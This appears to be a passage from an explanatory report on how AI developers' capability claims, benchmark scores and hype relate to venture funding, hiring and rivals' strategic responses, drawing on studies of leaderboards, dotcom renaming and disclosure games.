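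Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Finding them is useful work for a research assistant, but Weil's wording made it sound as if the model had produced the proofs itself. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers had repeated the claim before Weil deleted his post.

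### Claims that came true later

In March 2025, Dario Amodei told an interviewer that AI might be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "essentially all of the code" in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it.

Anthropic's own figures show roughly how late the forecast was. By about June 2026, Claude was writing 80% of the code that the company merged into its software, according to Rentier Digital's *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO*. Anthropic reported in the registration statement for its share offering that Claude had written over 90% of code contributions in September 2026. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, adds that the average engineer contributed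 over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. As Amodei had expected, engineers increasingly directed and reviewed Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

So the forecast missed its latest date by about a year, even at a company that uses Claude unusually heavily. If Amodei meant all the code in the world, it may have missed by more. But in 2025, taking the forecast seriously and expecting a delay would have been more accurate than dismissing it as a sales pitch.

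The 90% figure is also ambiguous. Montoro points out that the filing does not state how much of Claude's code is used without human editing or define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a large set of changes. Forty-five times as much code also doesn't mean 45 times as much progress, because AI can write long programs where a person would write short ones.

AI progressed even faster in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, less than a year after Weil's post, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes the result, which came with a version that software could check line by line. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. Both results are far more important than the ten Erdős problems, but they don't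 make Weil's earlier statement true.

### How a true score can mislead

Benchmark scores can give the wrong impression even when they are accurate. They matter to developers as well as investors. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, an RLHF Book lecture for people learning to train models, explains that developers use them to decide which version of a model to release.

One way to overstate a model's ability is to test many versions and publish the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten over the same three months. To see how much this could help, the researchers, several of whom worked for Cohere, a competing AI company, submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked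 between them.

A simple calculation shows what happens with ten copies. Suppose every copy has a true score of 1,050, but chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is about the amount of noise implied by the margins of error in the experiment, which were roughly 20 points either way. A single copy has only a 16% chance of scoring above 1,060, but the chance that at least one of ten will do so is 82%. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the expected best score is:

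*expected best = true score + c × standard deviation*

Here *c* depends only on the number of copies. For ten copies it is 1.54, so the best score averages about 1,065, or 15 points too high. For 27 copies, *c* is 2.0 and the best score averages 1,070. The developer can report that score truthfully even though no copy is better than the others.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, argues in *Our response* that this effect is small and temporary. New votes on the chosen model will again average 1,050, so its score should drop to about 1,058 once new votes equal old ones. Arena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also says that any developer may test several versions and that choosing the best one is a good use of a benchmark.

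Arena is right about chance errors, which shrink as votes accumulate. It also fairly objects to the larger gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which come from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. The paper reports these gains inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for 20 versions in another. But new votes do not remove a real advantage, such as being better at pleasing voters, and the public never sees how the other versions scored. Willison was disappointed that Arena had not addressed this concealment. Arena did promise that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

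Investors can read too much into even a perfectly measured score. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than how well a model performs in long tasks with serious consequences.

Scores can also mislead when a model has trained on the test. If Quaymark's customs software learned from the same declarations that an investor later used to check it, it could get 95% right by reproducing stored answers and then fail on a new shipment. Training on similar questions can also inflate scores, though less severely. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test of 500 questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that an AI judged those answers rather than people, so the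 result does not show how much the model would have gained on the leaderboard.

A developer's comparison with a rival depends on how hard the developer tries to get good results from the rival's product. If new code finishes a job in 8 seconds and well-written existing code takes 10, the new code is 1.25 times as fast. But a developer that compares it with clumsy code that takes 40 seconds can truthfully advertise a fivefold speed-up. Lange and colleagues list slow comparison code among the flaws in the standard kernel test. A developer can similarly favor its own AI model by giving it carefully written instructions and several attempts, while giving a rival's model a hasty instruction and one attempt.

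These gaps can influence how analysts value a company. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic 9.0 for the durability of its competitive advantage, citing a lead of 10.6 percentage points over an OpenAI model on a coding benchmark. But it also looked at independent tests run under standardized conditions, and considered Anthropic's popular coding product more important than the benchmark.

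### Stronger models that nobody outside can test

Developers can also understate what they have. Amodei said in the March 2025 interview that, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure about the model's safety and did not want to start a race. During those months, anyone who judged Anthropic by its public products would have underestimated it. That delay was longer than the gap between the leading American companies today, which Amodei says is usually a few months.

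In a more recent example, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics, on December 2, 2026. An internal model had found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. A sceptic who had tried the problem on a public model without success could have wrongly concluded that AI could not yet solve it.

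Developers sometimes do not know what their own models can do. Amodei said that nobody truly knows until a million people are using a model, because users find good and bad uses that the company did not expect. A cautious description written before release may therefore understate the model's abilities.

Outsiders cannot adjust for this by assuming that every laboratory has something better in reserve, because a company that was falling behind could pretend that it does too. The mathematical proof was unusual because anyone with the training could check it without access to the model.

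### Does hype sell shares?

Sceptics argue that laboratories exaggerate because they profit from it. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, points out that Anthropic published a paper about AI building itself three days after confidentially filing for a share offering. The paper warned that people could lose control of AI and called for a global pause, while showing off what an advanced Claude model could do. The blog calls this a strategy. It also reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, dismissed the underlying advance as faster coding entirely under human control.

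The incentive to overstate is large. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposes to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion for the company before costs. A claim that increased the share price by 1% would raise about $600 million more.

When the same interviewer raised the suspicion that Anthropic's talk of a mission was "all marketing", Amodei answered that the company had acted to its own disadvantage by delaying Claude, and by spending years studying the inner workings of AI models when that research had no commercial value and publishing the results for competitors to use. He also gave a 70% or 80% chance that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years, and acknowledged that people might spend the next decade laughing at him if progress stopped.

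This is a reasonable defense of Anthropic's sincerity, but a sincere person can still exaggerate. The registration statement is better evidence, because a company that used fear to sell shares would have every reason to use it there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing instead plays down the dangers considerably and presents Anthropic as much like a normal company as possible. However, the filing also describes using each Claude model to help build the next as central to the business. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case that Anthropic tries to attract investors with claims about what its models can do than that it does so with warnings of disaster.

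The leading laboratories have overstated particular results, sometimes seriously. Meta reported a high score for a model that most people could not use, and an OpenAI executive described a literature search as a set of discoveries. Both claims exaggerated real results, however, and the pace of AI progress since then gives little reason to think the laboratories invented the overall trend.

Five famous claims are not enough to establish how often laboratories exaggerate. Outsiders could check the four that proved factually wrong by downloading the model, running the code or asking the person who kept the list of problems. They can rarely check claims about internal models or engineers' productivity unless a company gives outside evaluators access. Fewer of these claims have been disproved, but that may only be because they are harder to check.

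## Do capability claims attract capital and talent?

AI companies received 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025, or $258.7 billion out of $427.1 billion, according to the OECD brief *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Investors may have been paying for impressive claims, but they may equally have been paying for products that work, the computers that any serious developer needs, or people with a good track record.

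### Where the money goes

Mega-deals brought in about 73% of AI funding in 2025, and the five largest deals raised nearly $63 billion. The average AI deal was worth $35.8 million, but the median was $5 million.

AI's share of venture capital has risen much faster than the amount invested in AI. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic boom, AI firms raised $257.3 billion, almost the same as in 2025 before adjusting for inflation. Their share nearly doubled over that period because investment in other companies fell from more than $540 billion to about $168 billion. It is unclear from these figures whether AI drew that money away or investors would have withdrawn it anyway when the boom ended.

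AI is less dominant in small early rounds outside software. *Do You Have to Build AI to Raise VC Money Today* (Walker, 2026) uses data from Carta, which manages startups' shareholder records. It covers 23,680 startups that raised between $250,000 and $5 million. AI startups accounted for 63% of rounds among companies selling software by subscription, about 40% in financial technology and hardware, and less than a quarter in biotech, energy and medical devices.

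Venture investors put $698.3 billion into companies worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The number of deals fell 23% (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). Most of the extra money went to companies that were already large. In the United States, mega-deals took 87.5% of venture funding in the first half of the year (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*).

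The first quarter was the most extreme. American companies raised $267.2 billion, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026). Five companies received $195.6 billion, or about 73% of that, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report by a data firm and the American venture industry's trade association. Four AI companies raised rounds of more than $10 billion: OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the self-driving car company Waymo. OpenAI's round alone was over $100 billion. Investors were concentrated too, with five venture firms raising 73.1% of the new money that funds collected that quarter.

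Nate's $42 million is about 0.02% of the $195.6 billion, so even a hundred frauds of that size would make up only about 2% of the total. If false claims have redirected a large part of the money going into frontier AI, they must have influenced the few enormous rounds.

AI's share of venture funding varies by place, period and who is counting. The table below compares the OECD's figure with one from NVCA (2026), the trade association's yearbook, and newer ones from SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), Dominguez's newsletter and International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

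| Period | Area | All venture funding | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | World | $427.1 billion | 61% | OECD |
| 2025 | United States | $320 billion | 65.4% | NVCA |
| January to June 2026 | United States | $412.7 billion | 86% | SiliconANGLE |
| January to September 2026 | United States | $515.8 billion | 82.7% | Dominguez |
| July to September 2026 | World | Not given with the share | Almost two-thirds | International Business Times |

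Much of the gap between the last two shares comes from the different periods they cover. Subtracting the six-month American figures from the nine-month ones leaves about $103 billion for the third quarter, of which AI companies received about $71 billion, or 69%. Later corrections to the data could change that estimate somewhat. Giant rounds don't close every quarter, and worldwide funding in the third quarter was $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), about half of what KPMG had counted in the first.

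### What counts as an AI company

Databases also disagree because no natural boundary separates AI companies from other companies that use software. The OECD identifies AI companies using categories assigned by Preqin, an investment data firm, and an automated search for AI-related keywords in company descriptions. If Quaymark changed its description from "customs filing service" to "AI customs agent", it could enter the AI total without changing its software.

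So part of any growth in AI's share may come from companies relabeling themselves, although relabeling cannot explain a $100 billion investment in OpenAI. Relabeling should affect counts of small deals more, since hundreds of ordinary software companies can add "AI" to their descriptions. The MMC survey had a similar weakness.

The categories within AI are no clearer. For 2025, the OECD counts only $35.3 billion for generative AI firms but $109.3 billion for "IT infrastructure and hosting", a category that includes Anthropic, Mistral and xAI as well as Databricks, which sells software for managing data. Neither figure measures how much venture capital went to frontier developers.

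Even estimates of the whole market's size vary. Subtracting the third-quarter figure from Kommersant's nine-month total leaves about $527 billion for the first half of 2026, while *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) gives $510 billion. Databases often add small deals months later, and some estimate the value of deals when the company didn't disclose it. Differences of a few percent between databases therefore mean little.

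### What happened when companies changed their names

During the dotcom boom, many listed companies changed their names and little else, which comes close to a good test of whether words alone attract investment. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), studied 95 companies that switched to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. They calculated each company's *abnormal return*, the change in its share price that movements in the wider market didn't explain.

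Abnormal returns over the ten days around the announcement were about 74%. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as those that did a lot, which suggests that investors were not reacting to real technology.

The gains did not fade in the months that followed, but the researchers were tracking prices before the crash of 2000, when almost all internet shares were rising. Companies also chose when to change their names, and some may have announced other good news at the same time. After the crash, Rau and other colleagues found that companies gained by removing "dotcom" from their names. It would be odd for both changes to reflect improvements in the business, so fashion is a better explanation for at least part of the effect.

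Something similar happened with blockchain, the technology behind bitcoin, though the gains were smaller and did not last. Jain and Jain (2019), in *Blockchain hysteria*, examined companies that added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names. Their shares outperformed for two months after the change, but the abnormal return had turned negative within five months. The sample was apparently only ten companies, so one or two extreme cases could have produced the result.

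Larger studies looked at announcements rather than names. *I am a blockchain too* covers 713 announcements by listed companies around the world and reports an average abnormal return of about 5% on the day of the announcement. Returns were higher for speculative announcements. In a study of 207 American stocks by Autore, Clarke and Jiang, summarized in CXO Advisory's *Stock Returns Around Blockchain Investment Announcements*, share prices rose 15% on news of a blockchain investment and then lost 10% over the next month. The effect was concentrated in "lottery-type" stocks, which people buy for a small chance of a huge gain.

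Listed companies are now adding "AI" to their names. Keenable's *Rename pops of 129–582% in a day, but the gains mostly melt* counts roughly 27 to 33 such changes in the United States since 2023. The gains in its title come from individual cases in the blockchain and AI booms, measured over different periods, so they can't be used to estimate a typical company's gain.

A higher share price brings money into a company only if the company sells new shares, but even a brief rise can last long enough for it to do so. A company could raise $23 million after a 15% jump by selling shares that would normally bring in $20 million. If the price fell back a month later, the buyers would bear the loss.

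### Does the AI label help a startup?

Venture investors have more opportunity than retail investors to check whether a company's AI label is accurate. They meet the founder, can ask for a demonstration, and cannot easily sell the following week. Two recent studies suggest that AI does not automatically help startups raise money, but neither directly tests whether investors reward capability claims.

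Sudarmaji (2026), in *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?*, compared 1,156 AI startups with 1,694 others. In their latest rounds, the AI startups raised an average of $115.18 million and the others $117.98 million. After adjusting for company age, industry, number of employees and market size, Sudarmaji estimated that being an AI startup added $0.89 million, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .869). That p-value implies a margin of error of about $11 million, so with sound data the study would have ruled out an AI premium of much more than 10%.

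However, the data do not look sound. They come from Kaggle, a website where anyone can share datasets. Each of eight funding stages, from a startup's first money to its stock-market listing, contains between 11% and 14% of the companies, although far more startups raise a first round than ever reach the stock market. Funding is also spread almost evenly over 15 industries, with "AI & Machine Learning" receiving 6.4%. Distributions this even suggest that the data may be artificial. The paper's table of funding stages also adds up to 924 AI startups rather than 1,156. This study is not a sound basis for conclusions about real investors.

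*Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?* (Impink and Wright, 2025) has fewer obvious problems. It compares software startups that used generative AI in product development with similar ones that did not. The AI users raised 15% less money, and the gap was larger in markets where many competitors had also adopted it. Startups aiming at broad markets raised 30% more if they adopted generative AI within six months of its release.

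One explanation is that investors saw little advantage in a tool that every competitor could rent. Another is that the AI users needed less money, since a startup that uses AI to write much of its code can hire fewer programmers. Weaker startups may also have been more likely to turn to AI, which matching companies on their visible features cannot entirely rule out. In any case, Impink and Wright studied what startups used, not what they told investors, and the two can differ.

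People who work with startups say the AI label has become less persuasive. Walker (2026), in *AI Buzzwords in Your Pitch Deck Will Not Cut It*, found that AI companies received half of the money invested in software startups on Carta in 2025, or 48% excluding the largest late-stage rounds. Walker concluded that investors now expect AI by default. The article quotes the communications adviser Lulu Cheng Meservey, who wants founders to skip the buzzwords and prove that their product does what they say.

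Investors learn less from a label as more weak startups adopt it. Suppose 20 out of 100 software startups have strong technology, and all 20 call themselves AI companies. If only 8 of the other 80 do the same, an investor who picks a startup with the label has a 71% chance of finding strong technology (20 out of 28). If 48 of the 80 do, the chance falls to 29% (20 out of 68). But founders can't drop the label, because in this example every startup without it is weak. Everyone ends up claiming to be an AI company, and investors learn very little from the claim.

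Unlike "we use AI", the statement "our software completes 95 declarations in 100 with no human help" is a capability claim, and an investor who believes it has a good reason to pay more. The Nate and Joonko cases suggest that some investors do, but both involve people who invested. Nobody sues a founder whose inflated claim failed to convince them, so court records can't be used to estimate how often such claims persuade investors.

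The studies of names and labels do not fill this gap. A better study would show investors pitches that were identical except for the automation rate they claimed and whether the founder offered a test to prove it. If investors offered the same price with or without the test, false claims would attract capital about as well as true ones. If they offered much more with the test, honest founders would have a way to stand out.

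Investors can more easily see what they are paying for with the largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell products that investors can use themselves, and they have customers, revenue and results on independent tests. The concentration of money in these companies does not by itself show that anyone was deceived, though inflated claims could still affect how much investors think the next model will be worth.

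### Skilled workers in the 1990s technology boom

Booms attract people as well as money, and those people may spend years on skills that soon go out of date. Hombert and Matray (2019), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, used French employment records from 1994 to 2015 to follow skilled workers who started their careers in information and communication technology. The share of new skilled workers starting in that sector rose from 17% to 31% during the boom, then fell to 19% when it ended. Established workers rarely changed sectors, so almost all of this movement came from people at the start of their careers.

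Those who joined during the boom started on 5% higher pay than similar people entering other sectors, but by 2015 they were earning 6% less. Their total earnings over the first fifteen years of their careers were about 4% lower, a loss of roughly €18,000.

Hombert and Matray tested two possible explanations by comparing people who entered the sector at different times. The boom may have attracted less able people, or technology companies may never have fully recovered from the crash.

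| When they started in technology | Starting pay compared with other sectors | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996, before the boom | Similar or slightly higher | About 6% lower by 2015 |
| 1998–2001, during the boom | 5% higher | 6% lower by 2015 |
| 2003–2005, after the crash | Slightly lower | Caught up |

Hombert and Matray conclude that skills learned during the boom lost value quickly. People who started before the boom could not have chosen technology because of it, yet they ended up just as far behind, which counts against the idea that the boom attracted weaker workers. Those who started after the crash caught up, so lasting weakness in the sector does not explain the losses either. Pay grew slowly only for people in scientific and technical jobs, not for managers and business staff in the same sector, and the problem was worse at more technology-intensive firms.

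Most of the relative decline in pay happened while people stayed in the same job, so job losses in the crash explained very little of it. The whole range of pay growth was lower, so a few spectacular successes did not make up for many failures. However, the records leave out people who moved abroad or paid themselves only through dividends, who may include some of the boom's most successful founders.

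Rapid technological change may have caused both the rush of investment and the loss of skills, so the researchers do not blame the boom itself for making skills obsolete. But a later version of the study, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), adds that investors had put more money into the firms whose workers would later lose the most productivity. Easy financing let these firms pay high wages and worsened the waste of talent.

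This research does not measure whether the companies had exaggerated, but it suggests that claims could redirect talent even if engineers don't believe them. If a company raises more money by overstating its technology and spends some of it on salaries, people may join for the pay while doubting the claim.

### Pay, new laboratories and acquisitions for staff

The pay premium for leading AI researchers is far larger than the 5% in France. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating how widely such terms were available and that they applied to a small number of senior roles. Bosworth did not deny that a few researchers could earn more than most startups will ever raise.

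Researchers also care about what they will be able to do in a new job. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2025 that recruits wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most AI chips. Few employers can afford large numbers of these chips. A claim that brings in capital can attract talent indirectly, because the capital pays for chips.

Engineers who take part of their pay in startup shares run a considerable risk. Dina reported that shares in American companies that last raised money in 2021 now trade privately at a 59.1% discount. An engineer who accepted $100,000 of shares at the 2021 price might get about $41,000 for them today. The employee bears that loss whether or not exaggeration caused it, and the price may have fallen for many other reasons.

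Investors have given large sums to researchers who left large laboratories to found their own, before the new companies had anything to sell. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in September 2024 with about ten employees. Another co-founder, Daniel Gross, said it would spend a couple of years on research before bringing a product to market. By April 2025, investors valued the company at $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, months before releasing its first product. Yann LeCun's new company raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to pursue an alternative to the language models that other laboratories were building.

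These companies offered investors a forecast and a team. They did not claim to have a working product, so they could raise money without making a false capability claim. Investors could check the founders' past work, some of which had helped create the technology that other companies were now selling.

Such an investment can also make sense if it will probably fail. Suppose a company will be worth $500 billion if its research succeeds and nothing if it doesn't. Ignoring the years of waiting and any shares the company sells later, investors at a $12 billion valuation break even if the chance of success is only 2.4%. If the founder persuades them that the chance is 4.8%, the break-even valuation doubles to $24 billion. No test at the time could distinguish those two probabilities. Exaggeration could therefore matter a great deal in these rounds, but it would appear in forecasts, which are much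 harder to disprove than claims about what a product can do today.

Investors also pay in advance in fields other than AI. Fusion developers, for example, raise money years before they expect to sell power. AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) is dominated by AI companies but also includes companies working on nuclear microreactors and fusion. The smallest round on the list was $300 million.

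Large companies sometimes pay billions to obtain a startup's people rather than its product. In August 2024, Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot company Character.AI and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion for a license from the AI coding startup Windsurf and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Both startups continued operating. The OECD brief notes that large technology firms may buy smaller ones, or hire their key employees, to fend off competition, so a high price does not prove that the startup's technology was good.

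AI startups had also bought 195 other startups in 2026 by early October, according to *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026), although that count does not separate deals for staff from deals for products or customers. The finance chief of Legora, which makes AI tools for lawyers, described acquisitions as a way to "accelerate what we're building". That could mean buying finished software, hiring a team that already works well together, or both.

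The evidence that pay attracts talent is much stronger than the evidence that false claims do. Researchers who move between leading laboratories are harder to mislead than most investors because they have worked with powerful models and know people at rival companies. True claims probably influence them as well, since someone who has watched a model solve a problem that the previous one could not has good reason to want to work on the next.

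Engineers who join a startup from outside the field know less, and their employer can keep them from finding out that its claims are false, as Nate's founder allegedly did. A startup could therefore use a false claim to recruit engineers and keep them for months, and part of the experience they gained would be in building workarounds for software that did not work.

Public retractions and apologies, such as Sakana's and HyperWrite's, offer one way to measure whether capability claims attract talent. If job applications rose after the original announcements and fell after the corrections, while pay stayed the same, the claims would be the most likely cause. The companies have little reason to publish their application records.

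## How should a rival respond to an inflated claim?

A company that hears a competitor boast about its AI can work harder, give up or carry on as before. The best response depends largely on how close the boast makes the race seem.

### Why a close race brings out the most effort

Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, compete for a prize worth $100 million. Each decides how much to spend, and neither gets its money back if it loses. A dollar spent by Alder achieves θ times as much as a dollar spent by Birch, so θ measures Alder's relative ability. Alder's chance of winning is:

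*θ × Alder's spending / (θ × Alder's spending + Birch's spending)*

Each firm keeps spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. That point turns out to be the same for both firms. If the prize is *V*:

*each firm's spending = Vθ / (1 + θ)²*

| Alder's relative ability (θ) | Spending by each firm | Birch's chance of winning | Birch's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
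| 0.25 | $16 million | 80% | $64 million |
| 0.5 | $22.2 million | 67% | $44.4 million |
| 1 | $25 million | 50% | $25 million |
| 2 | $22.2 million | 33% | $11.1 million |
| 4 | $16 million | 20% | $4 million |

Firms spend the most when they are evenly matched because an extra dollar is then most likely to change who wins. A firm that is well ahead can spend less, and one that is well behind would mostly waste its money by spending more. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, note that firms in earlier models of two-stage research races were similarly most willing to increase their efforts when they were close together.

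Now suppose Alder lies and Birch believes it. If Alder is a quarter as able as Birch but claims to be its equal, Birch raises its spending from $16 million to $25 million. If the two are equal but Alder claims to be four times as able, Birch cuts its spending from $25 million to $16 million. A bigger lie can have a smaller effect. If Alder is a quarter as able as Birch but claims to be four times as able, Birch still spends $16 million, because the race looks just as lopsided as before, but with Alder ahead.

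Birch might also drop out. If taking part cost each firm another $15 million, Birch would quit on hearing that Alder was just twice as able, because it would expect to make only $11.1 million before paying that cost.

These results depend above all on Birch believing the claim. They also assume that there is a single prize of known size, that the two firms choose their spending once and at the same time, and that both have enough money to spend what they like. If a follower can copy the leader cheaply, or second place is also worth a lot, Birch has less reason to react. The example also treats all effort alike, but a real developer can go faster by testing less as well as by spending more.

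In the same example, Alder gains much more from lying than Birch loses. Suppose Alder is only equal to Birch but passes for the runaway leader. Birch spends $16 million, and Alder does best to spend $24 million. Alder then wins 60% of the time, and its expected profit rises from $25 million to $36 million. Birch's expected profit falls only from $25 million to $24 million, so it has little reason to pay for an investigation.

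If Alder has a quarter of Birch's ability but convinces Birch that they are equals, it only hurts itself. Birch, alarmed, spends $25 million. Alder can then do no better than spend nothing, and its expected profit falls from $4 million to zero. If Birch were the only one listening, Alder would do better to stay quiet or seem even weaker than it is. It has a reason to overclaim only if someone else, such as an investor, is listening too.

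### Announcing a product early to scare off rivals

A firm that looks strong may try to keep rivals out by announcing a product long before it is ready. People in the software industry call such a product *vaporware* if it arrives very late or never. Song and Zhao list similar motives in research on patent races, where firms may reveal partial results to signal strength and commitment or to persuade risk-averse competitors to leave.

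The announcement can deter a rival that only partly believes it. Suppose Birch could spend $30 million developing a product that would bring in $50 million if Birch were the only seller, but $20 million if Alder sold one too. Birch should stay out if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Alder's product is real.

But such a bluff works only while few firms try it. Suppose 40 out of 100 firms in Alder's position really have a product, and all 40 announce it. If 12 of the other 60 make the same announcement, 77% of announcements are true (40 out of 52), and Birch stays out. If 30 do, only 57% are true (40 out of 70), and Birch goes ahead. The extra bluffs also make it harder for firms with real products to deter rivals.

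Reputation can limit bluffing. *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure* (Stocken, 2000) models a manager whose claims an investor cannot verify at the time. The claims convey nothing if the two deal with each other only once. When they deal repeatedly, the manager almost always tells the truth, provided the manager is patient, later financial accounts help show whether earlier claims were honest, and the investor judges the manager over a long enough period.

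The same reasoning suggests that Birch should take a claim more seriously if it comes from a developer that releases a new model every few months, because people would soon discover any exaggeration. A startup that will close without another funding round has much less to lose by exaggerating.

### When investors and rivals are both listening

If a company's public claims make its market look large, investors will pay more for its shares, but rivals will also expand.

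*Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) studies an established firm that knows how promising its market is and faces a possible new competitor. The firm can keep its information secret but cannot lie. If it has bad news, it wants to publish it to keep the newcomer out, so silence suggests good news. A firm with good news therefore can't keep the newcomer out by staying silent, and may as well publish the news and get a better price for its shares. When keeping competitors out matters enough, every firm reveals what it knows.

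*Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) acknowledges that this model deliberately gives too much weight to keeping competitors out. Needing money can also make firms secretive again. In *Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor* (Orhun, 2011), a high-cost firm in a strong market wants to hide from competitors, while one in a weak market wants to hide from lenders. Once firms have to borrow, both types may say nothing, since each benefits from being mistaken for the other.

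Neither model covers overclaims, because neither allows a firm to lie. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (Gigler, 1994) does allow lying. In its model, one firm knows the size of the market and makes a statement that costs nothing and that nobody can check. Investors then decide what share of the firm to demand for a fixed sum, and a competitor decides how much to produce.

In private, the firm will always tell investors that the market is large and tell the competitor that it is small, so both ignore these claims. A public statement can be believable because both audiences hear it, and a lie that helps the firm with one hurts it with the other.

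The table below shows what the existing owners keep, in millions of dollars, if both audiences believe the statement. It applies Gigler's equations to invented figures. The equations are set out in a set of teaching slides, Raghunandan (2015), *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*. If everyone knows the truth, the firm is worth $400 million in a small market and $900 million in a large one. If the market is large but the competitor thinks it is small, the competitor produces too little and the firm is worth $1,225 million. If the market is small but the competitor thinks it is large, the firm is worth only $225 million.

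| Money the firm needs | Small market, tells the truth | Small market, exaggerates | Large market, tells the truth | Large market, plays it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **300** | 200 | 800 | **919** |
| 200 | **200** | 175 | **700** | 613 |
| 300 | 100 | **150** | **600** | 306 |

A firm that needs $300 million in a small market would have to sell 75% of its shares if it told the truth, leaving the owners with shares worth $100 million. If it exaggerates, investors accept a third of the shares, and the owners keep two-thirds of a firm worth $225 million, or $150 million. The lie damages the business, but the owners still gain $50 million because investors bear much of the loss.

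With these figures, a firm in either kind of market does best to be honest if it needs to raise between about $158 million and $233 million. Below that range, a firm in a large market does better to understate the market's size. Above it, a firm in a small market does better to exaggerate, so a sensible investor or competitor would ignore what either kind of firm says. When the market could be any size, Gigler finds that a firm can credibly give only a range, such as "between 60 and 75".

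*Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms* similarly finds that the two pressures can produce truthful statements when they balance each other. It also finds that the threat of shareholder lawsuits helps only in certain circumstances.

Few startups sell as large a stake in one round as the firm that needs $300 million. But the example also assumes that the competitor's reaction would cost an exaggerating firm $175 million. A weaker reaction would make exaggerating profitable for firms that need less money, and with no reaction it would always be profitable in this model. Pitches to investors are often confidential, so competitors may never hear them. Nate's alleged claim of full automation would have been riskier if a competitor had been likely to respond.

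Due diligence and fraud law can make private claims more believable than they are in Gigler's model. Even so, an investor could learn something by asking whether a founder would publish a claim about the market.

### Claims about a lead and claims about what is possible

Willingness to publish a claim is a weaker test when a company is boasting about itself. "We are two years ahead of everyone" appeals to investors and may also discourage competitors, so the company has two reasons to exaggerate. "AI can now fill in customs declarations without help" also appeals to investors, but competitors learn from it that the product is worth building.

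Research on disclosure similarly distinguishes news about one firm from news about a whole industry. According to the summary in Beatty, Liao and Yu (2011), *The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Financial Reporting on Peer Firms’ Investments*, firms that compete by choosing how much to produce will produce less when a rival reports good news about itself or bad news about the industry. The incentives reverse if they compete on price, since a firm may cut its own prices in response to a stronger rival.

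Some experimental evidence supports treating the two kinds of news differently. In *Voluntary Disclosure Under Imperfect Competition*, which reports two experiments, participants playing competitors adjusted their production after industry-wide news but not after news about a single firm.

Claims about what is possible can be powerful because researchers often don't know whether a problem has a solution. Song and Zhao model two firms working on a first step that may be impossible. If it is possible, each firm has a constant chance of solving it at any moment. As time passes without success, both firms become more pessimistic and eventually quit.

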